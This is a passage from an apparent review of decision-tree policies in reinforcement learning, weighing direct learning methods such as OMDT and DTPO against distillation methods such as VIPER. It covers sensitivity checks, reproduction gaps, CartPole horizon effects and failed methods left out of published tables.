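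| A2C teacher instead of PPO | Direct learning | SYMPOL's lead grows from three tasks to all five |
| Best of several seeds | The more variable method | Swing-up estimates: 485 for VIPER, 530 for DTPO |
| Five minutes instead of two hours | Distillation over OMDT | VIPER ahead on 7 of 13 problems at depth 3 |
| Depth 4 instead of depth 3 | Distillation | OMDT's mean lead falls from 0.15 to 0.07 |
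| Pruning only the direct trees | Direct learning looks smaller | 50.5 nodes against 60.3 |

Most rows apply to a particular method, so we can't generalize from OMDT or DTPO to all direct learning, or from plain imitation to all distillation.

### Published criticism of these comparisons

Kohler and colleagues complain that benchmarks often omit the test-by-test method of Topin and colleagues because researchers, most recently Laforest and colleagues in 2025, wrongly think it needs a full model. But the method did so badly in the reproduction on CartPole that including it would probably not have improved the results for direct learning.

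The original paper doesn't specify its networks' activation functions or its DQN implementation, so the reproduction used two activation functions and a standard DQN implementation. This makes a failed reproduction harder to interpret, because the original combination may not have been among those tested.

Kohler and colleagues' results also show why one good tree is poor evidence for a method. If a paper compared only the best tree from test-by-test learning with a typical imitated tree, the methods would look nearly equal, even though the trees that test-by-test learning produced most often were useless. Kohler and colleagues argue that users want a method that finds good trees consistently, so studies should report the whole distribution of returns.

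Marton and colleagues object that VIPER's perfect CartPole score comes from the 200-step version, which is easier than the 500-step one. A tree that lets the cart drift off the track after 300 steps would score 100 per cent on the short version but only 60 per cent on the long one. This objection is sound. They also cite VIPER's return of 367 in the DTPO study as a sign that VIPER generally does poorly, but they don't mention that its teacher, a DQN, returned only 306. The low return therefore reflects the DQN more than distillation.

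Published tables can also leave out methods that failed. Vos and Verwer (2023) ran the hardened soft trees of Silva and colleagues but excluded them from the analysis because the trees did no better than random play. Direct learning would have looked much less reliable if those results had appeared next to OMDT's.
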